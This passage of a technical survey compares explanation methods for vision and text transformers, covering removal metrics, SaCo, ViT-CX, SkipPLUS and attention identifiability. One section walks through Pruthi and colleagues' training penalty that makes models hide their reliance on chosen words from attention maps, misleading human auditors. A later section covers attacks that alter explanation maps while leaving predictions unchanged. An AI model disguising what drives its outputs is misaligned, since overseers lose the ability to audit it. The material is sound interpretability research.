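A model trained on ordinary photographs has rarely been shown blank squares, so its response to them may be a poor measure of how much it relied on the missing pixels. In *ViT-CX*, Xie, Li and colleagues (2023) took a picture of a goldfish that a ViT classified with a score of 0.998 and set the fish's pixels to zero, leaving the background in place. The score fell only to 0.973, apparently because the blank area had the shape of a goldfish. When they added random noise to the blank area, the score dropped to 0.005. The first result alone would have suggested that the model hardly needed the fish.

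Blanks can also make a map look better than it is. Methods that rank single pixels often produce speckled maps. If the top 10% of pixels are scattered evenly over the image, removing them deletes about 26 of the 256 pixels in every patch. This damage to every patch may make the prediction collapse even if the map is uninformative, which probably explains the results for Integrated Gradients on ViT-Base. Its deletion area was 0.184, better than rollout's 0.251, but its insertion area of 0.263 was the worst of the 12 methods that Xie and colleagues compared. Its brightest pixel fell inside the box around the object in 10.6% of images.

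Patches can be removed more cleanly from a transformer's input, because the model can process a shorter sequence. *Explaining Through Transformer Input Sampling* (Englebert, 2023) drops tokens after the model has turned the patches into vectors and added their positions, which avoids feeding it unnatural images. *SkipPLUS* (Mehri, Fayyaz and colleagues, 2024) also leaves removed patches out of the input and keeps the correct positions for the rest. A ViT trained only on full sets of patches has not seen such sequences either, and the gaps in the positions could in principle still reveal an outline, but the model has no black shape or speckle to react to.

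Redundancy is a separate problem for every way of removing patches. Several parts of a photograph may each be enough for the label, just as "waste" or "dreadful" alone could be enough for a negative review. Xie and colleagues applied dozens of masks to each of ImageNet's 50,000 validation images. In 21% of the images, the average score for the class stayed above 0.9. Mehri and colleagues found that even adding patches in a random order did well on insertion tests, because a ViT soon recognises the object from whichever patches appear first. Random order did poorly on deletion tests, because the ViT can still recognise the object from the patches that remain.

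### SaCo and its comparison of pixel groups

In *On the Faithfulness of Vision Transformer Explanations*, Wu, Kang and colleagues (2024) object to removing pixels cumulatively. In one of their pictures, a map ranks an elephant's body highest and the sky lowest. The elephant is already gone when the sky is removed, so the resulting curve cannot show how much each region matters on its own. In another picture, the model's confidence had dropped by more than 0.9 once the top-ranked 30% of pixels were removed, whether the ranking came from raw attention, Chefer and colleagues' method or a random map.

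Their alternative is the Salience-guided Faithfulness Coefficient (SaCo). It sorts the pixels by their score on the map and divides them into $K$ groups of equal size, $G_1$ to $G_K$. For each group separately, it replaces the pixels with the image's mean value and records the fall in the predicted class's probability, $\Delta(G_i)$. It then compares every pair of groups. With $s(G_i)$ for the sum of the map's scores in a group,

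$$F = \frac{\sum_{i<j} \delta_{ij}\,\big[s(G_i)-s(G_j)\big]}{\sum_{i<j}\big|s(G_i)-s(G_j)\big|}, \qquad \delta_{ij} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } \Delta(G_i) \ge \Delta(G_j) \\ -1 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Suppose three groups have map scores of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and removing each one lowers the probability by 0.20, 0.02 and 0.05 respectively. The first group has the highest score and the largest effect, so its score differences from the other two, 0.3 and 0.5, are added to the numerator. The second group has a higher score than the third but a smaller effect, so their difference of 0.2 is subtracted. This gives $F = 0.6/1.0 = 0.6$. If every pair had the same weight, $F$ would be Kendall's $\tau$ between the map's scores and the effects of removal, which is 0.33 here. SaCo therefore resembles the 2019 correlation test, but it penalizes a misordered pair more when the two map scores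 are further apart.

Wu and colleagues tested ten explanation methods on three transformers (ViT-Base, ViT-Large and DeiT-Base) and three image datasets. Random maps always scored near zero on SaCo. On four common metrics based on cumulative removal, random maps scored comparably to real ones and sometimes beat methods such as partial LRP. Integrated Gradients did best on the three metrics that remove the highest-ranked pixels first, but worst on the one that starts with the lowest-ranked.

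This is a serious problem for those metrics, though cumulative removal may not be the only cause. Wu and colleagues' random maps gave each pixel a separate score, so removing pixels by score would have damaged every patch at once, unlike with the smooth maps they were compared with. Subtracting one area from the other would also have put a random map near zero, without a new coefficient.

The table shows SaCo scores on ImageNet, averaged over the three transformers. Gradient-weighted attention is a later method by Chefer and colleagues that leaves out relevance propagation. AttCAT multiplies each token by its gradient and by the attention it receives.

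| Method | 5 groups | 10 groups | 20 groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient-weighted attention | 0.60 | 0.46 | 0.37 |
| Chefer and colleagues' relevance method | 0.57 | 0.39 | 0.29 |
| Partial LRP | 0.46 | 0.31 | 0.23 |
| AttCAT | 0.32 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| Rollout | 0.34 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| Raw attention | 0.32 | 0.18 | 0.14 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.18 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.17 | 0.11 | 0.10 |
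| LRP | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

Wu and colleagues conclude that attention-based methods, except for raw attention, are generally more faithful than others. They also measured what the gradient and the other layers each contribute, using ten groups.

| | Last layer | All layers |
|---|---|---|
| Attention weights alone | 0.18 | 0.25 |
| Attention weights times gradients | 0.38 | 0.46 |

Adding the gradient roughly doubles the last layer's score, while adding the other layers raises it by only a third. The gradient probably helps more because it is the only part that depends on the class.

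SaCo has weaknesses of its own. It checks only which of two groups had the larger effect, so a difference of 0.001 in the probability counts as much as one of 0.5. When the image is redundant, many comparisons may depend on such small differences. SaCo also favors maps with more contrast. Squaring the scores in the three-group example gives 0.36, 0.09 and 0.01, which leaves the ranking of the groups unchanged but raises $F$ from 0.6 to 0.77. The number of groups can also change the order of the methods. Raw attention scores higher than Integrated Gradients with 5 or 10 groups but lower with 20.

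SaCo's scores for how well a method explained each image correlated only weakly with those from the four older metrics (0.18 to 0.22), while the older metrics correlated at 0.48 with one another. Wu and colleagues take this to mean that SaCo measures something the others do not. It could equally mean that the result of any single study depends in large part on the choice of metric.

### Explanations built without attention weights

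Wu and colleagues did not test the gradient without attention, so their results don't show whether the attention weights are needed. Two other studies address this question.

Xie and colleagues argue that attention weights show how much the CLS token draws on each patch token but not what the patch token contains. Their method, ViT-CX, uses the contents instead. In ViT-Base, each patch token in the last layer has 768 entries, and taking the same entry from every patch gives a 14 by 14 map. ViT-CX enlarges these 768 maps, merges similar ones into about 63 masks and applies each mask to the image. It then adds up the masks, giving more weight to those that keep the class score high.

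This sum includes two corrections. The first adds noise to the hidden pixels, then adds back the amount by which the same noise lowers the score of the unmasked image. The noise lowered the goldfish's score from 0.998 to 0.991 when nothing was hidden, so the mask that hid the fish gets a score of $0.005 + 0.007 = 0.012$ instead of 0.973. The second correction divides each pixel's total by the number of masks that cover it. Without this division, the map mostly shows how often the masks cover each pixel when nearly every masked image still scores close to 1.

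The table gives results for 5,000 ImageNet images. The last column is the share of images in which the brightest pixel fell inside the box that people had drawn around the object.

| Method | Deletion, ViT-Base | Insertion, ViT-Base | Deletion, DeiT-Base | Insertion, DeiT-Base | Inside box, ViT-Base (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rollout | 0.251 | 0.517 | 0.406 | 0.642 | 60.9 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.212 | 0.456 | 0.250 | 0.743 | 50.5 |
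| Chefer and colleagues' relevance method | 0.201 | 0.542 | 0.286 | 0.717 | 77.1 |
| Gradient-weighted attention | 0.209 | 0.549 | 0.271 | 0.736 | 70.9 |
| ViT-CX | 0.161 | 0.620 | 0.211 | 0.802 | 86.4 |

ViT-CX did best on every measure, but this is weaker evidence against attention than it appears. ViT-CX hides parts of the image and records the effect, much as the deletion and insertion tests do, which gives it an advantage in them. The two corrections also account for much of its lead. Without them, it scored 0.339 for deletion and 0.686 for insertion on DeiT-Base, worse than both methods by Chefer and colleagues. Token contents alone therefore did not produce better maps than gradient-corrected attention. Using them does, however, allow ViT-CX to work on transformers such as Swin that have no CLS token.

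Mehri and colleagues tested methods developed for text transformers on three vision models: EVA Large and a ViT-Base with patches of 8 by 8 pixels, both trained on ImageNet, and a ViT-Base for bone X-rays. Most of these methods start with attention, account for other parts of each layer, and combine the layers by rollout. In their original form, they performed worse than gradient-weighted attention.

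Mehri and colleagues partly blame the multiplication of scores across layers. As a simplified example, if a patch scores 0.1 in each of 12 layers, the product is one trillionth, while the sum is 1.2. Methods that set negative values to zero have a further problem, because a single zero can reduce the product for a whole route to zero. A method called ALTI produced almost empty maps on the ViT-Base trained on ImageNet and did worse than a random order, yet it was competitive on EVA Large. With another method, GlobEnc, values vanished on EVA Large but not on ViT-Base.

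Their remedy, SkipPLUS, replaces multiplication with addition and ignores the first half of the network. It treats each later layer as if it were the start of a shorter model, makes a map of that layer's tokens, and adds the maps:

$$\text{SkipPLUS}(f, A) = \sum_{\ell=\lceil L/2 \rceil}^{L-1} A(f_\ell)(x_\ell)$$

$A$ is any explanation method, $f_\ell$ is the part of the model from layer $\ell$ onwards, and $x_\ell$ holds the tokens that enter it. In a 12-layer ViT, the sum covers the last six layers. Summing the layers this way improved the attention-based methods, including plain attention weights, so part of their poor performance came from how researchers had combined the layers.

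SkipPLUS applied to DecompX performed best overall. DecompX splits the vectors inside the network into the contributions of individual tokens and follows these to the output. The product of input and gradient, which uses no attention weights, was also among the top performers when SkipPLUS combined the layers, so a good map does not require attention weights in these models. Adding them can still help, since a version of AttCAT, which uses them, did best on the insertion tests with EVA Large.

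Mehri and colleagues report that methods which do well on deletion also tend to outline the object well, but Integrated Gradients did well on deletion and pointed at the wrong place in almost nine images out of ten. The difference may come from how the two groups removed pixels. When whole patches are removed, a speckled map can no longer improve its deletion score by damaging every patch.

### Attention maps and medical experts

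*Evaluating Visual Explanations of Attention Maps for Transformer-based Medical Imaging* (Chung, Won and colleagues, 2025) tested raw attention from the last layer on four kinds of images: colon polyps, breast tumours in MRI scans, inflammation of the oesophagus, and bone X-rays with fractures or implants. The researchers trained ViT-Base on each kind from four sets of initial weights, one random and three from training on ImageNet, either with labels or with the label-free methods DINO and MAE. They compared attention with Grad-CAM and with Chefer and colleagues' relevance method.

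Medical experts drew a box around the diseased area in 50 images from each collection. A map scored a hit if its brightest point lay inside the box. For the overlap score, Chung and colleagues took the brightest 5% of pixels, drew the smallest box that contained them, and divided the area it shared with the experts' box by the total area of both. The table gives averages over the four collections, calculated from Chung and colleagues' results.

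| Initial weights | Hits (%): Grad-CAM | Hits (%): attention | Hits (%): relevance | Overlap: Grad-CAM | Overlap: attention | Overlap: relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 46.5 | 63.0 | 43.0 | 0.28 | 0.26 | 0.23 |
| ImageNet with labels | 43.5 | 62.0 | 67.0 | 0.27 | 0.38 | 0.45 |
| DINO | 59.0 | 76.5 | 75.5 | 0.27 | 0.36 | 0.43 |
| MAE | 37.5 | 72.5 | 70.5 | 0.28 | 0.42 | 0.46 |

Attention had more hits than the relevance method in 10 of the 16 combinations of images and initial weights, fewer in 4 and the same number in 2. The relevance method scored higher on overlap in all 12 combinations that started from pretrained weights. Chung and colleagues therefore suggest using attention to find the most important point in an image and the relevance method for everything else. But the overlap score may understate attention's performance, because a few stray bright patches, which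 many ViTs produce in plain backgrounds, would stretch the box around the top 5% even when the brightest point was correct.

Results differed widely between the collections, which the averages don't show. On breast MRI, no method's overlap exceeded 0.08, and attention hit the tumour in 18% to 52% of images. On the polyps, the three pretrained models were all about 99.6% accurate, but attention had hits in 36% of images after pretraining with labels, 68% with DINO and 96% with MAE. The model that started from random weights was less accurate, at 96.0%, but its attention also had hits in 96% of images. A model whose maps agree more often with the doctors therefore isn't necessarily more accurate.

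Agreement with the experts' boxes, like agreement with object outlines, is only indirect evidence about what the model used. Chung and colleagues acknowledge that spurious correlations can make such tests misleading, and that large boxes inflate the scores on the oesophagus and bone images. *Towards Evaluating Explanations of Vision Transformers for Medical Imaging* (2023) also found that a relevance method, TransLRP, outperformed the alternatives on chest X-rays with COVID labels.

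### Filtering the heads

In *There is More to Attention*, Ayyar, Benois-Pineau and Zemmari (2025) argue that attention is a useful explanation once the noise is filtered out. Rollout averages the heads in each layer, so heads with flat maps can obscure those with clear ones. Their method, RFEM, keeps the heads separate by multiplying the matrices of head 1 across all 12 layers, then doing the same for head 2, and so on. In each of the 12 products, it sets a value to 1 if it is at least $K$ standard deviations above that product's mean, and to 0 otherwise.

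A larger $K$ makes the filter stricter, and values between 0.5 and 1 worked best in most of the paper's tests. RFEM then adds up the filtered maps, giving more weight to heads with a higher maximum. A second version, RFEM-Class, first multiplies the attention weights by the gradient of a class score.

Keeping the heads apart in this way can make the RFEM map depend on how the heads are numbered. The numbering is arbitrary, so head 1 in one layer has no special connection to head 1 in the next. Renumbering the heads within a layer, along with their parameters, could change the map without changing any prediction.

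The method nevertheless did well in removal tests. On 5,000 ImageNet images, Ayyar and colleagues measured the difference between the lowest-first and highest-first areas. A random map scored 0.02, and a fixed bright spot in the centre scored 1.26. RFEM scored 8.05 and RFEM-Class 8.33, behind only AttnLRP, a recent form of relevance propagation for transformers, at 8.69. The other four methods ranged from 1.31, barely above the central spot, to 7.90.

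Results on MexCulture, a collection of photographs of Mexican buildings, show how much the filter and the gradient each contribute. SAW, an earlier method, adds gradients to rollout but does not use the filter.

| Deletion area (lower is better) | Without filter | With filter |
|---|---|---|
| Without gradient | 0.345 (rollout) | 0.323 (RFEM) |
| With gradient | 0.296 (SAW) | 0.282 (RFEM-Class) |

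The gradient improves the score by 0.041 to 0.049, and the filter improves it by 0.014 to 0.022. This agrees with Wu and colleagues, who used a different collection and metric and found that the gradient is the most valuable addition to attention. The scores vary a lot between images, with standard deviations of about 0.15 to 0.18.

Ayyar and colleagues also compared the maps with human attention. They had records of where people looked while identifying the architectural style of 284 of the buildings, and maps of where people pointed with a mouse on 1,000 everyday scenes from the SALICON collection. The table gives the Pearson correlation between the maps and this human data.

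| | Rollout | RFEM | RFEM-Class | AttnLRP | Grad-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buildings | 0.410 | 0.450 | 0.489 | 0.417 | 0.388 |
| Everyday scenes | 0.550 | 0.603 | 0.676 | 0.673 | 0.630 |

The results of the human comparison depend heavily on the measure. On the everyday scenes, AttnLRP had nearly the highest correlation, but it scored 0.494, about the chance level of 0.5, on a measure of whether a map picks out the places where people pointed most. Insertion was of little use for comparing methods on the same scenes, because all seven scored between 0.515 and 0.518.

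Ayyar and colleagues argue that agreement with people should take precedence over other criteria, since people are the ones who read the maps. That would put plausibility ahead of faithfulness and could mean discarding a more faithful map. AttnLRP, for example, did best in the removal test on ImageNet but came near the bottom in agreement with people on the buildings.

RFEM's speed advantage is less disputed. It took 0.012 seconds per image, about the same as rollout, while AttnLRP took 0.09 seconds and Chefer and colleagues' relevance method took 0.18.

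### Why the rankings differ

Methods with the same name can use different calculations. *Grad-CAM for Vision Transformers* (2026), an audit of published adaptations, found that several methods described as Grad-CAM apply gradients directly to attention weights, whereas the original method first averages the gradients, then uses the averages to weight whole feature maps. The adaptations also differ in which layer they use and in whether they average the attention heads before or after applying the gradient.

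*LeGrad* (2024) also finds that raw attention beats Grad-CAM, but by 3 points instead of the 10 reported by Chefer and colleagues. It uses the same pixel-masking test on ViT-Base. When the highest-ranked pixels are masked first, its areas under the curve (lower is better) for raw attention (24.01) and rollout (20.06) are almost identical to theirs. Its area for Grad-CAM is 26.89, however, while theirs was 34.06. Another method in its comparison, AttentionCAM, scored 33.54, so that method is probably closer to what Chefer and colleagues called Grad-CAM.

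A similar confusion may affect LRP. It was among the worst methods for Wu and colleagues and for Chefer and colleagues, yet it clearly beat rollout in *What Helps—and What Hurts*. That paper presumably uses "LRP" to mean Chefer and colleagues' newer relevance method, since the highest-first area it reports, 0.174, is close to that method's 0.170 and far from the 0.419 Chefer and colleagues reported for plain LRP.

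Differences between models also affect which method does better, so a result from one model may not hold for another. In Xie and colleagues' insertion test, rollout beat Grad-CAM on ViT-Base (0.517 to 0.456) but lost to it on DeiT-Base (0.642 to 0.743). The images were the same, and DeiT differs from ViT mainly in how it was trained.

The most consistent finding is that attention maps are better with gradients than without them. Wu and colleagues found this on three transformers, Xie and colleagues on two, and Ayyar and colleagues on the buildings. The ranking of the leading methods is much less certain, because the paper that introduces a method usually ranks it first.

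### The 2019 correlation test on a vision transformer

No one seems to have published a rerun of the original correlation test on a vision transformer. A rerun would rank the 196 patches of an image by attention, by gradient and by the effect of removing each patch alone, then calculate $\tau$ over the 19,110 pairs of patches. Studies of vision transformers generally use gradients to build better maps rather than to check attention.

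The half of the test that removes patches would be hard to interpret, because ViTs often keep their prediction when a large part of the image is missing. Removing one patch may change the score so little that the ranking of patches is mostly noise. The same problem arose with unimportant words in long film reviews.

SaCo with 20 groups is the nearest substitute, though each group still holds as many pixels as about ten patches. Raw attention's score falls from 0.32 with 5 groups to 0.18 with 10 and 0.14 with 20, and it would be lower still for single patches if the decline continued. In the 2019 tests, the mean $\tau$ between attention and leave-one-out importance ranged from 0.05 to 0.44 for models with a BiLSTM. The two measures weight their pairs differently, so the figures are only loosely comparable, but they are not evidence that raw attention ranks patches in a ViT any better than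 it ranked words in those models.

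## Whether a different map with the same prediction refutes the first

Jain and Wallace also argued that attention is not explanation because very different attention weights often gave the same prediction. This counts against an attention map only if a good explanation must be the only one, and Wiegreffe and Pinter disputed that requirement. For a vision transformer, a second map could come from new weights imposed on the same network, from another network with the same predictions, or from the same network given a slightly altered image. The network never computed the imposed weights. In the other two cases, both maps could be accurate, because another network may work differently and an altered image may change how the same network works.

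### New weights in the same network

Each row of an attention matrix in ViT-Base holds 197 weights, which combine 197 value vectors into an output of only 64 numbers. Different weights can therefore produce the same output, as Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019) proved for self-attention in *On Identifiability in Transformers*. If $\delta$ is a change to one row of weights and $V$ contains the value vectors, the output stays the same and the weights still sum to 1 when

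$$\delta V = 0 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \sum_{j=1}^{n} \delta_j = 0$$

With $n$ tokens and value vectors of length $D_h$, these are $D_h + 1$ equations in $n$ unknowns, which leaves at least $n - D_h - 1$ independent directions in which the weights can change. For ViT-Base that is $197 - 64 - 1 = 132$. With patches of 8 by 8 pixels, the model has 785 tokens and at least 720 free directions. The new weights must also be non-negative. A softmax never produces an exact zero, so a small enough step in any free direction keeps them all positive.

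This result is stronger than Jain and Wallace's in one respect. Their alternative weights only had to keep the final prediction within a tolerance, whereas these weights preserve the head's whole output, so every later calculation is identical.

However, the proof does not show that the alternative maps look different. Take a head with three tokens whose values are the single numbers −1, 0 and 1. Its weights can change only along $(1, -2, 1)$ without changing the output. The output is 0 for weights (0.3, 0.4, 0.3), and also for (0.5, 0, 0.5) and (0, 1, 0), and the last two do not overlap. But weights of (0.98, 0.01, 0.01) can only move between (0.97, 0.03, 0) and (0.985, 0, 0.015), a difference no one would notice in a heatmap. Brunner and colleagues make the same point about attention that falls almost entirely on one token. Exclusivity rules out only very different explanations, so the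 proof is a much stronger objection to flat maps than to sharply peaked ones.

Brunner and colleagues suggest subtracting the part of the weights that has no effect on the output, and call the remainder effective attention. They tested it on BERT with passages of up to 128 tokens. BERT's value vectors have 64 numbers, so effective and raw attention were identical for passages shorter than 64 tokens, and their correlation fell as the passages grew longer. The subtraction also removed the large weights on the separator token in the middle layers, which agrees with Kobayashi and colleagues' finding that the separator has short vectors and adds little. A ViT-Base always has more than 64 tokens, but Brunner and colleagues did not test images.

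Effective attention is hard to read as a heatmap. In the three-token example, it turns (0.98, 0.01, 0.01) into (0.485, 0, −0.485). The third token's score is now as large as the first's, with the opposite sign, although the head gave it a weight of only 0.01. Effective attention is the vector with the smallest Euclidean norm that produces the head's output, and it can differ from the weights the head used. *Effective Attention Sheds Light On Interpretability* (2021) also notes that the scores can be negative or greater than 1.

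Naim and Asher (2024), in *On Explaining with Attention Matrices*, use a similar projection that keeps the sum of the weights at 1. They report that the original and adversarial weights of text models have the same projection when their predictions match. They also claim to prove that the projected weights are never negative, but in the three-token example, (0.98, 0.01, 0.01) projects to about (0.82, 0.33, −0.15).

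### Whether the network could compute those weights

A head cannot produce arbitrary weights, because it calculates them from queries and keys. *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification* (Bhardwaj, Majumder and colleagues, 2021) raises this objection to the proof. If the queries and keys have 64 numbers each, every row of scores that enters the softmax is a weighted sum of the same 64 rows, so the score matrix has rank at most 64.

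Bhardwaj and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer on IMDB and took reviews of 66 to 128 tokens. For each review, they constructed 1,000 alternative attention matrices that left the head's output unchanged. The head could not have produced any of them, because they all required scores of rank higher than 64. This is weaker evidence than it seems, since they changed every row at random, and a random matrix almost always has full rank. A deliberate search might find alternatives within the limit. Bhardwaj and colleagues still describe the weights as prone to being non-unique.

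A rough count for a single heatmap supports their objection. If the keys and values stay fixed, the CLS token can change its weights only through its query, which has 64 numbers. The output it has to match also has 64 numbers, so one would expect isolated alternatives at most, not a continuous range in 132 directions. But a ViT can make the same prediction without reproducing every number in every head's output, so the count does not rule out a very different map.

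Developers can also lengthen the value vectors so that different attention weights can't produce the same output. When Bhardwaj and colleagues increased them from 64 to 512 numbers and added the heads' outputs instead of concatenating them, accuracy on IMDB rose from 80.3% to 87.7%. ViT-Base would need value vectors of at least 196 numbers for this.

Uniqueness may not matter much for explanation. Researchers would need it if they had to infer the attention weights from the output, but software can read the weights directly from the network. The proof's more useful lesson is that part of a head's attention may have no effect on its output, so a patch can look bright on the map because of attention that didn't affect the output. Even unique weights can mislead if the vectors they multiply have absorbed information from neighbouring words.

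### A model trained to hide what it uses

In *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations* (2019), Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues shared Wiegreffe and Pinter's objection to weights that the model itself never produces. They instead trained models to give little attention to certain words while still using them. They chose these words in advance, picking ones the model needed for high accuracy, whereas Wiegreffe and Pinter had trained their adversary to differ from a base model's map in any way it could.

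Their method adds a penalty to the usual training loss:

$$\mathcal{R} = -\lambda \log\Big(1 - \sum_{i} \alpha_i m_i\Big)$$

Here $m_i$ is 1 if word $i$ is on the forbidden list and 0 otherwise, so the sum is the total attention on forbidden words. With $\lambda = 0.1$, the penalty is about 0.07 when half the attention falls on those words and almost zero when none does. For models with many heads, one version of the penalty applies to the head that gives the forbidden words the most attention, because an auditor might inspect each head separately.

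In the first task, models had to distinguish surgeons from other physicians by their biographies, and Pruthi and colleagues forbade words such as "she" and "Mr". They removed most of the female surgeons and male non-surgeons from the data to encourage the models to use gender. In the second task, the models predicted the person's gender, which the pronouns alone determined. In the third, Pruthi and colleagues joined each film review to an unrelated sentence from Wikipedia and forbade the whole review. In the last, the models predicted from a reference letter whether a student had gained admission, and the student's percentile and rank were forbidden. The table gives results in percent for $\lambda = 0.1$. For BERT, it gives the attention of the head that attended most to forbidden words.

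| Model and task | Accuracy without the words | Accuracy, ordinary training | Accuracy, with penalty | Attention on the words, ordinary | Attention on the words, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiLSTM, occupation | 93.3 | 96.4 | 96.4 | 50.3 | 0.08 |
| BiLSTM, gender | 63.3 | 100 | 100 | 96.8 | <0.000001 |
| BiLSTM, sentiment | 49.1 | 76.9 | 60.6 | 77.7 | 0.04 |
| BiLSTM, letters | 74.7 | 77.5 | 76.9 | 4.9 | 3.9 |
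| BERT, occupation | 95.0 | 97.2 | 97.1 | 99.7 | <0.001 |
| BERT, gender | 72.8 | 100 | 99.9 | 99.7 | <0.001 |
| BERT, sentiment | 50.4 | 90.8 | 90.7 | 96.2 | <0.01 |
| BERT, letters | 68.2 | 74.7 | 76.7 | 28.9 | 0.6 |

Penalising a BiLSTM for attending to gender words in the occupation task cut its attention to them from 50.3% to 0.08%, while its accuracy stayed at 96.4%. A BiLSTM without those words reaches 93.3%, so the penalised model was probably still using them, though the margin is only three points. The gender task is more convincing because no model without the pronouns exceeded 72.8%. A model with 100% accuracy must therefore be using them, whatever its attention map shows.

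The method did not always work. On the sentiment task, the BiLSTM lost about 16 points of accuracy, and a simpler model that attends directly to word vectors fell to chance under a stronger penalty. Pruthi and colleagues suspect that these models were too small to keep attention off the words they relied on and still classify well. They call this task the only outlier, but the BiLSTM on the reference letters is arguably another. The stronger penalty removed nearly all its attention to the percentile and rank, and its accuracy dropped to 74.2%, about the same as without that information.

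Pruthi and colleagues found two ways the models got around the penalty. In the gender task, the researchers set the remaining attention on pronouns to zero after training. The BiLSTM still classified over 99% of biographies correctly, because its encoder had copied information from the pronouns into neighbouring vectors. The model without an encoder fell to about 50%. It had kept a small weight on the pronouns and made their vectors longer to compensate. Multiplying each weight by the length of its vector, as Kobayashi and colleagues do, would reveal the long vectors but not the copied information.

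BERT's success is harder to explain, because Pruthi and colleagues had tried to prevent such copying. Forbidden and permitted words could attend only to words of their own kind, and only the CLS token could attend to both. They describe multiplying the attention weights by a mask of ones and zeros. If they did not rescale the remaining weights, a permitted word's output would still shrink whenever the mask removed weight from a forbidden word, which could leak some information.

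Translation gave a similar result. Attention to the English words that matched each German word fell from 20.6% to 7.0%, but the BLEU score dropped only from 24.4 to 23.7, compared with 18.5 for uniform weights. A translation model may therefore need non-uniform attention without needing the map people expect.

### What the trained models prove

The misleading maps also misled people in a very small test. Pruthi and colleagues showed three graduate students 50 biographies for each of three BiLSTMs, all about 96% accurate on the occupation task. The students thought gender had influenced 66% of the predictions when they saw the ordinary model's heatmaps, but none when they saw heatmaps from the penalised model or from an adversary like Wiegreffe and Pinter's. They rated the ordinary maps 3.00 out of 4 for capturing what drove the predictions, the penalised model's maps 2.67 and the adversary's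 1.00. The adversary usually put all its attention on one uninformative word, whereas the penalised model still highlighted sensible words such as "medicine".

These experiments show that a dark patch on a heatmap is not evidence that the model ignored the word underneath, at least when the developer had a reason to hide the model's use of that word. They are better evidence than the 2019 adversaries because the experimenters knew what the models had to use. They do not show that the ordinary model's map was wrong, since that model put half its attention on gender words and did use gender. The penalised model is a different model with its own misleading map, which refutes the first map only for someone who cannot tell which of the two models they have.

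An outside auditor of a ViT is in that position, and would have to cover the suspect part of the image to see whether the predictions changed.

### A slightly altered image

Hu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Interpretation Faithfulness for Vision Transformers*, are concerned with changes to the input. They show examples in which altering an image too slightly for people to notice makes a ViT's heatmap highlight the wrong region. They define a faithful ViT as one that resists such changes. For every altered image $x'$ within a distance $R$ of the original image $x$,

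$$\frac{|T_k(x) \cap T_k(x')|}{k} \ge \beta \qquad \text{and} \qquad D(\hat{y}(x), \hat{y}(x')) \le \gamma$$

$T_k$ is the set of the $k$ highest entries in the attention output, and $D$ measures how far apart the predictions are. With $k = 10$ and $\beta = 0.8$, at least eight of the ten highest entries have to stay the same.

This is a definition of stability, not of faithfulness as Jacovi and Goldberg use the word. A network that ignored its input and produced the same map and prediction for every image would satisfy it. In *[Re] Improving Interpretation Faithfulness for Vision Transformers*, Kurek, Trejter and colleagues (2025) repeat the study and make a similar criticism. They would prefer to call a network that meets the definition a robust ViT.

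To make a ViT more stable, Hu and colleagues add random noise to the image, remove it with a diffusion model (a network trained to clean up noisy images), and give the cleaned image to the ViT. They repeat this with fresh noise and combine the results. The idea is that an attack depends on a precise pattern of small pixel changes, which the noise masks and the diffusion model removes.

The experiment used a standard attack that changes each colour value by at most 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. The paper does not say that the attack held the prediction fixed, and attacks of this type normally aim to change it. If the network now classifies the image as a different animal, its map should change too, so the experiment is not a clean test of whether two maps can accompany one prediction.

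Their reported figures also raise questions. For the same ViT on ImageNet, they give classification accuracy under attack as 78% with raw attention and 82% with Chefer and colleagues' relevance method, although the choice of heatmap cannot change what the network predicts. They also report that Grad-CAM's overlap with the object is 0.58 under attack, which is higher than the 0.41 Chefer and colleagues measured without an attack.

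Kurek and colleagues obtained lower scores for most of the existing methods but confirmed the main trend. The table shows their results for overlap with the object (mIoU) on attacked images, without and with smoothing. They also added a newer method, Attribution Rollout.

| Method | ViT, without | ViT, with | DeiT, without | DeiT, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw attention | 0.43 | 0.46 | 0.44 | 0.38 |
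| Rollout | 0.52 | 0.58 | 0.48 | 0.47 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.42 | 0.47 | 0.39 | 0.47 |
| LRP | 0.40 | 0.41 | 0.37 | 0.36 |
| Relevance method | 0.52 | 0.58 | 0.46 | 0.60 |
| Attribution Rollout | 0.53 | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.61 |

Smoothing helped every method on the ViT but made raw attention worse on DeiT. Kurek and colleagues suggest that methods without gradients benefit less, though rollout on the ViT is an exception. The relevance method may gain partly because its map depends on the predicted class, so if smoothing restores the correct class, it also restores the map for that class. Raw attention does not depend on the predicted class, and the attack seems to have damaged it less. Its overlap was 0.46 in Chefer and colleagues' test without an attack and 0.43 here, while the relevance method's overlap fell from 0.62 to 0.52.

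The mathematical guarantees held up less well than the experiments. Kurek and colleagues found a counterexample to one theorem, could not follow part of the proof of another, and published revised versions of both. They could not vouch for the algorithm that calculates how large a change a ViT can withstand. They also disagreed that the method is efficient, since it increased running time more than tenfold in some cases. Their study was limited because they had only an outdated version of the code and ran the classification tests on 4,000 images instead of 50,000.

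### Same prediction, different image

Other researchers have kept the prediction fixed while changing the map. *Right Predictions, Misleading Explanations* (2026) reports altering images so that CLIP's explanation maps change in a chosen way while its predictions stay the same. It also cites 2019 work by Dombrowski and colleagues that did this to attribution maps, which score pixels by their contribution to the output. *eXIAA* (2025) describes an attack on three kinds of attribution map, including gradient maps and Integrated Gradients, and reports that it was more effective on transformers. If failing this kind of test disqualified attention as an explanation, it would also disqualify the gradients that Jain and Wallace used to judge attention.

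Even a clean result of this kind would not show that either map is false. Suppose a ViT labels a photograph "gull" mainly because of the beak, and after an invisible change it gives the same label mainly because of the wing. The two maps should then differ. Treating the difference as an error relies on Jacovi and Goldberg's prediction assumption, that similar decisions on similar inputs come from similar reasoning. That assumption may not hold here, because attackers choose changes that exploit a network's irregularities. To show that a map became wrong, a researcher would have to cover each part in both versions and find that the network relied on the same one each time. An unstable map is still a practical problem, since a user cannot draw lasting conclusions from a heatmap that changes with invisible noise.

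### The 2019 experiments on image classifiers

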